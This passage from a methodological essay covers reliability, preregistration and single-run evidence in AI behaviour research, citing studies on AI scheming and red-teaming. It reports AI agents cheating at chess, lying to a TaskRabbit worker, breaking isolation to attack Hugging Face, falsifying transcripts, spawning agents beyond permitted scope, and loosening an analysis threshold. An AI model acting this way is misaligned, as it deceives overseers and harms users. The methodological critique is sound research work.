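Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of coders, and it can handle missing labels. It compares the observed disagreement *Dₒ* with the disagreement *Dₑ* expected by chance:

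α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, and in the example above it is about 0.45. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Parikh's three human coders reached an alpha of only 0.46 on the manner categories. This average can hide large differences between categories, so Parikh also compared each person's labels with the models' combined label, which included a category only if at least three of the six models marked it.

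| Category | Parikh's kappa with the models | First student's | Second student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way and conceded the point | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Held and named the user's feelings | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Held and offered an alternative | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Held and warned of the consequences | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Held and cited its own rules or nature | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

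Everyone could recognise a concession, but warnings were much harder to identify. Parikh, who had written the definition, agreed with the models on warnings less than either student did. The figures are rough because they come from only 50 transcripts. For example, the 95% interval for Parikh's agreement score of 0.34 runs from 0.08 to 0.60.

Low agreement between coders makes a rate unreliable, but a comparison between models may still hold. The three human coders found models citing their own rules or nature in two, six and none of the 50 transcripts, so how common this is remains uncertain. But the model coders found it in 37% of conversations with Google's models, compared with an average of 12%, and the difference remained when Parikh dropped the coders made by Google. A text search for self-references, which requires no judgment, also ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation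 of 0.75).

### Agreement is not accuracy

Kappa and alpha show whether a coding procedure is reliable but, as with a questionnaire, that doesn't make it valid.

Coders who make the same mistakes will agree more than coders who make different ones. Suppose two coders each give every transcript a yes-or-no label, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the transcripts and give the same wrong label to only 1%. If their mistakes are identical, they agree on every transcript, and 10% of the shared labels are wrong. The second pair scores higher on any agreement statistic, although its second coder adds no information.

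A flawed codebook can lead independent coders to make the same mistakes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of models that hacked a chess program to avoid losing. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which is clearly cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Two coders applying that definition could agree about every game and still count ordinary bad moves as hacks.

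### The ape-language precedent

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the history of ape-language research to warn about involved observers interpreting their own subjects. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words to express new meanings. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, reported that Koko knew more than 1,000 signs. Patterson's collaborators regularly accused her of overinterpreting Koko's signs and picking the best anecdotes for the media.

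These researchers mostly watched the animals, interpreted their signs and wrote down the most impressive examples. They did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Washoe's "water bird" could be a new compound word, or she could have signed "water" and "bird" separately because she saw both. A second coder who saw only the anecdote couldn't tell which.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. When he counted the signs and replayed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange, and no grammatical structure. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

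Terrace was not a neutral observer, since he had once hoped to take Nim to Africa as an interpreter. His recoding was convincing because it covered the whole record, including the dull parts and the trainers' behaviour. Researchers who study AI agents could do the same more easily, because the software can log every message and tool call. But outsiders can recode the material only if the researchers publish the complete logs.

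Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, has repeated several of these mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, uses vague theories, and attributes intentions to models without enough evidence. One example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied about being blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Since the prompts and transcript are not public, nobody else can check how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

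They don't conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they say some of the research already meets high standards. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI capabilities are growing fast. Adding every possible control could delay a study until it no longer matters, so releasing a rougher report early is sometimes justified. But they argue that the field has favoured speed too heavily.

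A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies published a mostly sympathetic reply. The researcher agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need good controls, but argued that controls matter less when testers are looking for any exception to a rule that a model should always follow. This is a fair defence of publishing single cases, but someone still has to establish that the case was an exception, and a second reader with access to the transcript could help.

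The two sides disagree more about language. In the reply, one side defended words such as "belief" and "goal" as the most accurate way to describe the character a model plays. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve "deception" for cases where a model gives false information while holding an accurate picture of the truth. A codebook could make this condition partly checkable by requiring evidence, such as a tool result in the log, that the model received the correct information before making the false statement.

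For *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers independently coded 19 studies from this literature and settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure, how fully it covered it and how far its results would generalise. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but they rated its existence only "weakly plausible". No study met their standard for a stronger conclusion that a model had any of the eight dangerous properties they considered. This supports the complaint about rigour. The low ratings came from weaknesses in the tests, so they are not evidence that the models were safe. The studies also covered only models released up to mid-2025.

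### Does a second language model count as independent?

Human coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use another language model as the second coder. The second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Model coders can err by favoring their own output (self-preference), but they can also misread the codebook in the same way, even when none of them wrote the material.

All the second coders in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) were models. Zhu compared successive versions of the safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Each important change was classified by whether the company had announced it, partially announced it or left it out in its own account of the revision. A Claude model did the first round of coding on 710 rows, and Zhu individually reviewed some of them.

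Zhu then ran the same model on all the rows three more times. On whether a change had been announced, alpha was 0.86 among the new runs but only about 0.70 between them and Zhu's reviewed codes. The "partially announced" category appeared much more often in the new runs than in the reviewed codes. From the 0.86 alone, readers could not have known that a person interpreted the categories differently.

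The reruns were still useful because they revealed an unclear boundary. Zhu reread all 249 disputed rows and had fresh copies of the model recode them without seeing the earlier labels. As a result, Zhu changed 125 announcement codes, including 84 from "silent" to "partially announced". But Zhu had written the codebook and knew the hypothesis, and no other person coded the material.

Two different Claude models later coded a sample of 50 rows. On the three announcement categories, their agreement with Zhu's final codes was below Krippendorff's minimum (alphas of 0.59 and 0.60), but their agreement with each other was higher (0.79). This had a modest effect on the results. When partial announcements are counted as silent, companies failed to announce 52% and 55% of the changes in the sample under the two models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's. Zhu describes the agreement among models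 as "evidence about the procedure". It shows that several models can apply the codebook in similar ways, but not that they apply it correctly.

Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Parikh's six model coders came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their alpha of 0.66 was well above the human coders' 0.46. The models may have read more carefully, or they may have shared habits that people lack. To decide between these explanations, Parikh adjudicated the disputed labels, accepting 113 and rejecting 73. The human coders' alpha then rose to 0.79, and Parikh's revised labels matched the models' at 0.83.

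Parikh warns that these higher figures are partly circular. One person had made all the rulings, and at least three models had already proposed 112 of the 113 accepted labels. But some evidence suggests that the models had noticed things Parikh had missed. Parikh revised the first set of human labels before one of the students began coding, and that student never saw the models' labels. The revision raised Parikh's kappa with the student on warnings from 0.26 to 0.80. If Parikh had merely copied the models' errors, the revised labels should not have moved so much closer to the student's.

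A model given no information about the study's purpose produced 15 of Parikh's 17 manner categories after reading the same transcripts. But when Parikh asked three other models to predict which categories readers would apply consistently, their predictions correlated only weakly with the human results (0.28, which could easily be chance). The study still needed people to find out which categories were dependable.

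### Checking the labels that decide the result

A judge can agree with people on most of the material and still be wrong on the cases that matter most. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on logs in which a database query had never returned its results. The user then asked a question that couldn't be answered without those results. To see what would get the model to disclose the problem, Rocchia compared telling it to be honest with asking it to add a structured record of unresolved issues.

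Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers. In four of 100 logs, the honesty instruction led the model to say it couldn't answer and the structured record did not. The reverse never occurred. With only four such cases, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125).

Before seeing the results, Rocchia committed to checking a sample from each of the judge's categories by hand and to making no claim if agreement in any category fell below 80%.

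| The judge's label | Rocchia agreed on whether the answer admitted it could not be given |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the missing results | 15 of 15 |
| Mentioned them but answered anyway | 14 of 15 |
| Said it could not answer without them | 11 of 15 |

Overall agreement was 40 out of 45, or 89%, which would have passed. But agreement on the third category, on which the comparison depended, was only 73%. Rocchia also confirmed just one of the four decisive labels, and using the human labels reversed the direction of the difference. Rocchia therefore drew no conclusion about whether there was an effect.

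The human coder, Rocchia, had created the tool that used the structured record, and the three decisive labels that Rocchia rejected had all favoured the competing instruction. The labelling sheet did not show which instruction the model had received, but the wording of an answer sometimes revealed it. A second human coder with no connection to the tool would have made the human check more convincing.

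In the first phase of the study, the same judge had done well on the simpler question of whether the structured record mentioned the missing results. Rocchia confirmed 23 of the 24 labels that decided that comparison. A model that codes one question accurately may therefore not do so on another, even when both concern the same logs.

Researchers can measure how much a second model misses when ground truth exists. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra as a reviewer of short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, using hidden tests to determine which programs were defective. A single review flagged about 11% of the defective programs. Over eight reviews, Terra flagged 30% of them at least once, but also 16% of the correct ones. All the defective programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so their faults were probably hard to spot. Even so, the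 lack of an objection from Terra was weak evidence that a program worked.

Dong also shows why a second model can be useful. An automatic check that compared the numbers in scientific reports with their sources caught all 49 inconsistent reports. It caught none of the 25 reports whose false result also appeared in the results file and the log, but the model flagged 23 of them.

### Blinding and outside measurement

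Recoding old transcripts can correct their labels, but it can't show whether new runs would give the same result. That requires measuring again, preferably on new material and by someone else. Parikh used new material, writing six more conversations after freezing the codebook. On the original conversations, companies' models had differed in six of the manner categories. On the new ones, they differed again in four of those six, but not clearly in citing their own rules or nature, one of the categories human coders had agreed on least.

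Outside testers of commercial models also risk leaking their tests. Questions they send to the developer's servers may end up in training data, and the next model may score well because it has seen them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot designed to prevent this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the testers could not see the weights of Google's model and Google could not see the test questions. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

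The pilot used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both sides first checked a signed fingerprint of the software inside. They then uploaded the encrypted model and questions, and the enclave ran the test. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used unreleased safety questions from the industry group MLCommons to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and relatively small model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

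"Double-blind" means something different here than in medicine, where neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received which treatment. AVERI's staff knew whose model they were testing when they rated its answers, so the enclave did nothing to prevent their expectations from influencing the ratings. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that the testers could not inspect all of Google's code and that the security checks relied partly on Google's own services. They report no scores, so the pilot shows a way to keep test questions secret but provides no new measurement of the model's safety.

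## What does the lack of preregistration allow?

Without preregistration, researchers can decide what an experiment was testing after they see the results. Even honest researchers can reach false findings this way, because each choice may look reasonable when they make it.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that researchers can get an impossible result by making flexible choices and not reporting them. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The students were real and the statistics legitimate, but the researchers had left several of their choices out of their first account of the study.

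They also simulated experiments in which nothing had any effect, to see how often a researcher with some freedom would still find a result significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher can choose after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 more people to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
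| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

A researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value is valid only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. In their notation, a preregistered test is *T*(*y*; *φ*), where *y* is the data and *φ* stands for choices such as which groups to compare and which observations to exclude. If those choices depend on the data, the test is *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), and the usual p-value is not valid.

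Suppose a tester runs one simulated town for each of two models. One town has more theft, so the tester compares theft and concludes that the model in that town is less honest. If theft had been equal but one town had split into factions, the tester would have compared factions instead. The tester makes only one comparison and never feels they are searching for a result, but many different outcomes would each have produced a finding.

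### Evidence from research on people

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Although 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were half as large on average. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the social sciences and successfully replicated 151 of 274 positive claims (55%). Flexible analysis is only one possible cause of these failures. Journals also prefer positive results, and some of the original researchers were probably lucky.

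Reanalysing the same data isolates the effect of the analyst's choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 published studies, for a total of 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original one, although 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects.

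### Many metrics, one headline

A simulation can produce dozens of metrics, and each one tested is another opportunity for a false positive. Suppose two models behave identically and a tester compares them on eleven independent metrics at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. With 20 metrics it is 64%. Metrics from the same simulation are often related, which lowers these figures. If all eleven always moved together, the chance would be 5%.

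The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of metrics, which lowers it from 5% to 0.45% for eleven metrics. A two-sided permutation test needs at least six runs of each model to reach that lower threshold. A tester who had registered one main metric in advance could keep the 5% threshold, which four runs of each model can reach.

Without preregistration, someone can choose the headline result after seeing the scores, and will usually find something striking to report even if the models are identical. Single-run evaluations have no significance test to filter out these chance differences. If four identical models get one run each, any given model has a 96% chance of coming first on at least one of eleven independent metrics. With two identical models, the largest of the eleven gaps will exceed 2.6 standard deviations of run-to-run variation about half the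 time.

### Choices peculiar to AI experiments

Experiments with AI agents add many choices that studies of people don't have. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists more than 30 choices in all, including these:

| Choice | How it can steer the result |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewording the instructions until the expected behaviour appears |
| Model and version | Reporting only the models that show the effect, or switching version after early results |
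| Temperature and random seed | Trying settings until the responses fit the hypothesis |
| Budget | Allowing more tokens, steps or time in the condition that is supposed to do better |
| Retries | Repeating failed attempts only when this improves the score |
| Refusals | Dropping them, asking again or counting them as answers, whichever helps |
| Metric | Defining success after reading the output, or reporting the best of several measures |
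| Runs | Running some conditions more often than others and showing a selection |

Even a minor choice can change the finding. Suppose a tester puts a model in the same situation 100 times, and it cheats 15 times, plays fair 45 times and refuses to play 40 times. The cheating rate is 15% if refusals count as not cheating and 25% if the tester leaves them out. Either method is defensible, but researchers often don't say which they used. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) describes refusal handling as underreported and mentions a study that kept asking a model until it gave a number.

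Choosing which run to show also creates a bias. If a tester runs a simulation five times and publishes the best run, its score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the model's true mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. A reader can't tell whether the published run was the best of five or the only one.

Researchers can't easily guess which choices matter. In the repeated game that Ye and colleagues studied, describing the rules in moral terms made models cooperate more, while changing the display of the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. Even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had language models label text for 37 tasks and then tested hypotheses using the labels. On several tasks, the risk of a wrong conclusion was above 50% even though the labels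 scored more than 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

### Why the search is easy and invisible

Studies of people also leave researchers many choices, but recruiting and paying new participants limits how many they can try. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their tasks and scoring are fixed. Vaccaro argues that neither limit applies to experiments with AI agents, where there are thousands of reasonable versions to try and running another may take seconds and cost pennies. The published paper does not show the versions that researchers abandoned.

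Long simulations are a partial exception, because a tester with the budget for only one run of each model can't try 50 prompts at full length. But they can still try prompts in short pilots, and choosing metrics, categories and episodes from the log after the run takes almost no work.

To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across these versions ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

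A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even have claimed that the effect held across three models, since nine models offer 84 possible sets of three. The range may also reflect real differences in how susceptible the models are and how much anchoring each question produces. Vaccaro presents the test as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

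AI agents can now search for a favourable analysis themselves. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents carried out nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, while others encouraged the agent to look for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The prompts shifted the results even among analyses that an AI auditor had accepted as valid.

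In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a similar instruction barely changed one agent's estimates, but the agent's written conclusions almost always claimed support for the hypothesis. In one run, it loosened its own threshold to use a result with p = 0.10. Fixing only the calculations in advance would therefore leave some flexibility in interpreting the results, so a plan also needs to specify which results would count as support.

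### What goes into a preregistration

In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the following before they collect data:

- the exact model versions and settings, with limits on tokens, time and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses
- which analyses will test hypotheses and which are exploratory
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
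- what they will do with refusals and malformed answers
- the version and prompt of any model used as a judge, and how they will handle its refusals or disagreements between judges
- every prompt, model and setting they will use to check robustness, all of which they must report
- which outputs, data and code they will share

The researchers also confirm that data collection hasn't begun. The history of pilots matters because without it, someone could try fifteen prompts, register the one that worked and present the result as a fresh test. Such piloting is often a sensible way to develop an experiment, but readers need to know about it to judge the evidence.

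The plan can include decisions that depend on early results, as long as researchers set the rules before seeing those results. For example, they can commit to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%.

### Registering a study for the next model

Ordinary preregistration is weak when the model is already available, because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately before registering it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose committing to the first suitable model that a company releases after the registration date.

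The test used two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and decided which day had fewer calories. No one had intervened between the two days, so the second should have had fewer calories about half the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies. Some setups used neutral instructions, some nudged the model towards the false finding, and others changed the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. Whenever a setup produced the false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so on the next model released.

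| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% AI-generated | 50% lower on the second day |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

Most of these comparisons used models released before the researchers registered their own plan. The first suitable model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Of the seven setups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

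The diary figure of 73% is close to what chance alone would produce, because a model that answered at random would score below 53% on 100 pairs about 69% of the time. Only two of the 44 results reached 59%, the score needed for significance in a one-sided test on 100 pairs. The diary test therefore shows mainly that lucky results often don't repeat, and testing the same model on new diaries might have shown this too.

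The peer reviews give better evidence that tuning can fail to transfer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reviews in batches of ten, it labelled 13 of the 100 as AI-generated, while the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none. But ten of the 23 false findings each rested on exactly three reviews, so changing one label would have removed any of them. The 23 cases also came from only 12 models and are not independent, so the reported 95% interval of 54% to 88% is probably too narrow.

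Choosing the setup strategically, for example by picking the one that had worked best on the current model, still failed at least 60% of the time. The protocol also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built such effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second test of the same model did. Waiting for a better model would not have been enough alone, because at least one setup still produced a false finding on four of the six models released after registration.

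This protocol suits claims about language models in general. For a claim about one particular model, the researcher needs to register new runs of that model, because testing its successor can't settle the claim.

### Objections to preregistration

Preregistration is useful even when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar, though some researchers see little point in it then. Repeating the published version only shows that it gives the published result. It doesn't reveal how many other versions the researchers tried, and few reviewers have the time or money to test the alternatives.

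A more serious objection to preregistration is that exploration is legitimate and often produces the most interesting findings. Nobody can register a hypothesis about behaviour they haven't imagined. Vaccaro agrees, and asks only that researchers label exploratory work, which suggests hypotheses, separately from confirmatory work, which tests hypotheses fixed in advance. The same data can't both suggest a hypothesis and test it. A tester who notices agents fixing prices in one run has a hypothesis, and can test it by writing down what counts as price-fixing, registering that definition and looking for it in new runs.

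Ye and colleagues would also require less robustness testing for exploratory work than for claims about causes, and the most for simulations that guide policy. But they think even an exploratory result should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model, and a single run can't meet that standard.

Before researchers can carry out their plan, a company may also withdraw a model version or alter a model without changing its name. Thomas and colleagues handle replacement by registering rules for which models qualify, such as a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. In the period they studied, the median wait for the next suitable model was about ten days. If something breaks, researchers can also amend the plan and disclose the change, as Fujimura did when adding a pilot run. An amendment made after seeing results offers less protection.

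Preregistration can't stop determined cheating. A researcher could register many plans and publish only the one that works. Two registration sites make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF eventually makes registrations public.

Registration also doesn't fix a bad metric or a weak design. It doesn't remove the bias from a model's grades of its own work, or add runs to a comparison that has only one per condition. In Rocchia's registered study, the planned check showed that the judge was unreliable, but the plan couldn't make the judge's labels correct.

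Even a sound preregistered analysis is only one of several that might have been reasonable. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce exaggerated effects but to do little about disagreements between equally defensible analyses. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, adds that researchers have an incentive to register designs that differ from published ones, which could fill the literature with careful studies that contradict each other.

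One solution is to register a set of reasonable versions and publish every result. This used to take too much work for most studies, but Bertran and colleagues point out that the same agents that make selective reporting easy can also run the alternatives with little effort and show how much the conclusions vary.

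## What can a single run establish?

A single run can refute a claim that something can't happen. If a company says its AI agents can't contact one another, one verified message between two of them refutes the claim, and further runs would only show how often such messages occur. One run can also show that a behaviour is possible in the setup tested, that a test is broken, or that agents fail in a way nobody had thought to look for.

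A single run can prove that a behaviour is possible, expose flaws in the test, and reveal unexpected behaviour. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 did all three. The company ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the agents influenced one another, this is one observation of how often such attacks happen, not 1,200. It still proves that agents can coordinate on this scale and that the isolation failed. METR also found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, which the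 test was not designed to measure.

A single run can prove that a test is broken more easily than it can prove the test sound. A scorer that rejects a correct solution has a fault, but one that accepts it may still misjudge other solutions. Similarly, one success shows that a task is possible, while one failure could mean that the task is impossible or that the agent is weak.

These conclusions apply to the setup the researchers tested. Batalis points out that a model that can find errors planted in a laboratory protocol may still be unable to help a user fix a failed experiment. Running the same setup more times doesn't show whether its results extend to other tasks. In *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026), models read mystery stories and named the characters involved in the crime. In 31 of 37 scorable runs on one story, the models named the same wrong set of characters. This is good evidence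 that the story misleads these models, but it is only one story, and Zou and Xu don't infer a general mechanism from it.

### What makes an occurrence count

The event has to be checkable in a record other than the model's own account, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter that record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the changes it saw were small. A log kept by the server that an agent contacted is therefore better evidence than a transcript the agent could edit.

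Records usually prove actions more clearly than motives. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour. They treat individual transcripts as "proofs of real-world existence". They accepted screenshots, which people can fake, as well as links to conversations on the chatbots' own sites, which they consider tamper-proof. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's drive. The loss of the files is on record, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences might explain the most harmful incidents better than a hidden goal does.

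The setup must not have scripted the behaviour. If a prompt tells a model to lie, or makes lying the only way to finish the task, a lie shows that the model can lie but not that it would otherwise. A run is stronger evidence when the model does something its instructions forbade. In another of the posted incidents, a Gemini agent that was allowed only to plan reportedly started a second agent with permission to edit files, which then made the changes. Heavy prompting is legitimate for testing whether a model can do something dangerous, as long as the tester reports the result as a capability.

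Other people need the full prompt to check whether the behaviour was scripted, and the full log to confirm that it happened. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but notes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. METR's investigators could check more because OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it.

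### Seen once, or not at all

A single run also provides a little evidence about how often a behaviour occurs. Let *p* be the probability that it occurs in a run. A one-sided 95% confidence limit excludes every value of *p* that would have given the observed result, or a more extreme one, less than 5% of the time. If the behaviour occurred in the only run, the probability of that result was *p*, so the limit excludes only values of *p* below 5%. If it did not occur, the probability was 1 − *p*, so the limit excludes only values above 95%.

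If the behaviour doesn't occur in any of *n* independent runs, the upper limit solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, called the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 runs. If a reader knows only that the behaviour occurred at least once in *n* runs, the lower limit is 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*).

| Runs | Never seen: the rate is at most | Rule of three | Seen at least once: the rate is at least |
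|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.02% |

The same reasoning applies to a perfect record of successes. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. Its output eventually passed a conformance check in all 604 cases, so its success rate on similar cases is at least 99.51%.

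Medical researchers face the same problem with rare harms. Nayak (2010), in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*, explains that detecting an adverse event that affects one patient in 1,000 takes a study of more than 3,000 people, which is rarely practical. Doctors therefore sometimes discover rare harms only through reports of single cases. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long.

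The number of runs matters because a model can occasionally fail on a prompt it usually handles safely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled responses to fixed prompts 100 times per configuration and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature 0. A model that fails on a prompt at that rate will look safe in 94.5% of single attempts. A tester would need 53 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

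*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the thoroughness of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A clean result is informative if the test would probably have exposed an unsafe model but not a safe one. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a skilled campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, since (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) is 1/9. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

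A single clean run can therefore be strong evidence, but only if the tester knows how reliably the test catches the behaviour. Kaur suggests checking this by running the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and says laboratories almost never report the result of such a check. The check may also overstate the test's reliability if the target model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. The whole campaign of attacks counts as one trial, even if there are a hundred of them, because the attacker adapts each attack to the previous responses.

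### How many runs went unreported?

Suppose a behaviour occurs in either 20% of runs or 1% of runs, and a reader gives the higher rate a 10% chance of being right. A tester then runs the evaluation once and sees the behaviour. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the higher rate becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.69

One sighting has raised the probability from 10% to 69%. A clean run would have lowered it only to 8%.

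Now suppose the tester ran the evaluation 30 times and published only a run in which the behaviour occurred. With a 20% rate, the chance of having at least one such run to publish is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. With a 1% rate it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The probability of the higher rate is now

(0.1 × 0.999) / (0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.26) = 0.30

The published log could be the same in both cases, word for word. What it says about the rate depends on how many other runs there were:

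| Runs behind the one published sighting | Probability that the rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 300 | 10% |

With 300 runs, the tester would almost certainly have found something to publish at either rate, so the published example gives the reader almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

Publishing all the runs could reverse the conclusion. If the behaviour occurred in exactly one of the 30, the probability of the higher rate falls to 0.5%, because a 20% rate would usually have produced about six occurrences. Kaur finds the same reversal in benchmarks. Exactly one harmful answer to 520 prompts is nearly seven times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, because a 1% rate would have produced about five. The number of unreported runs and their results can therefore matter as much as the published result.

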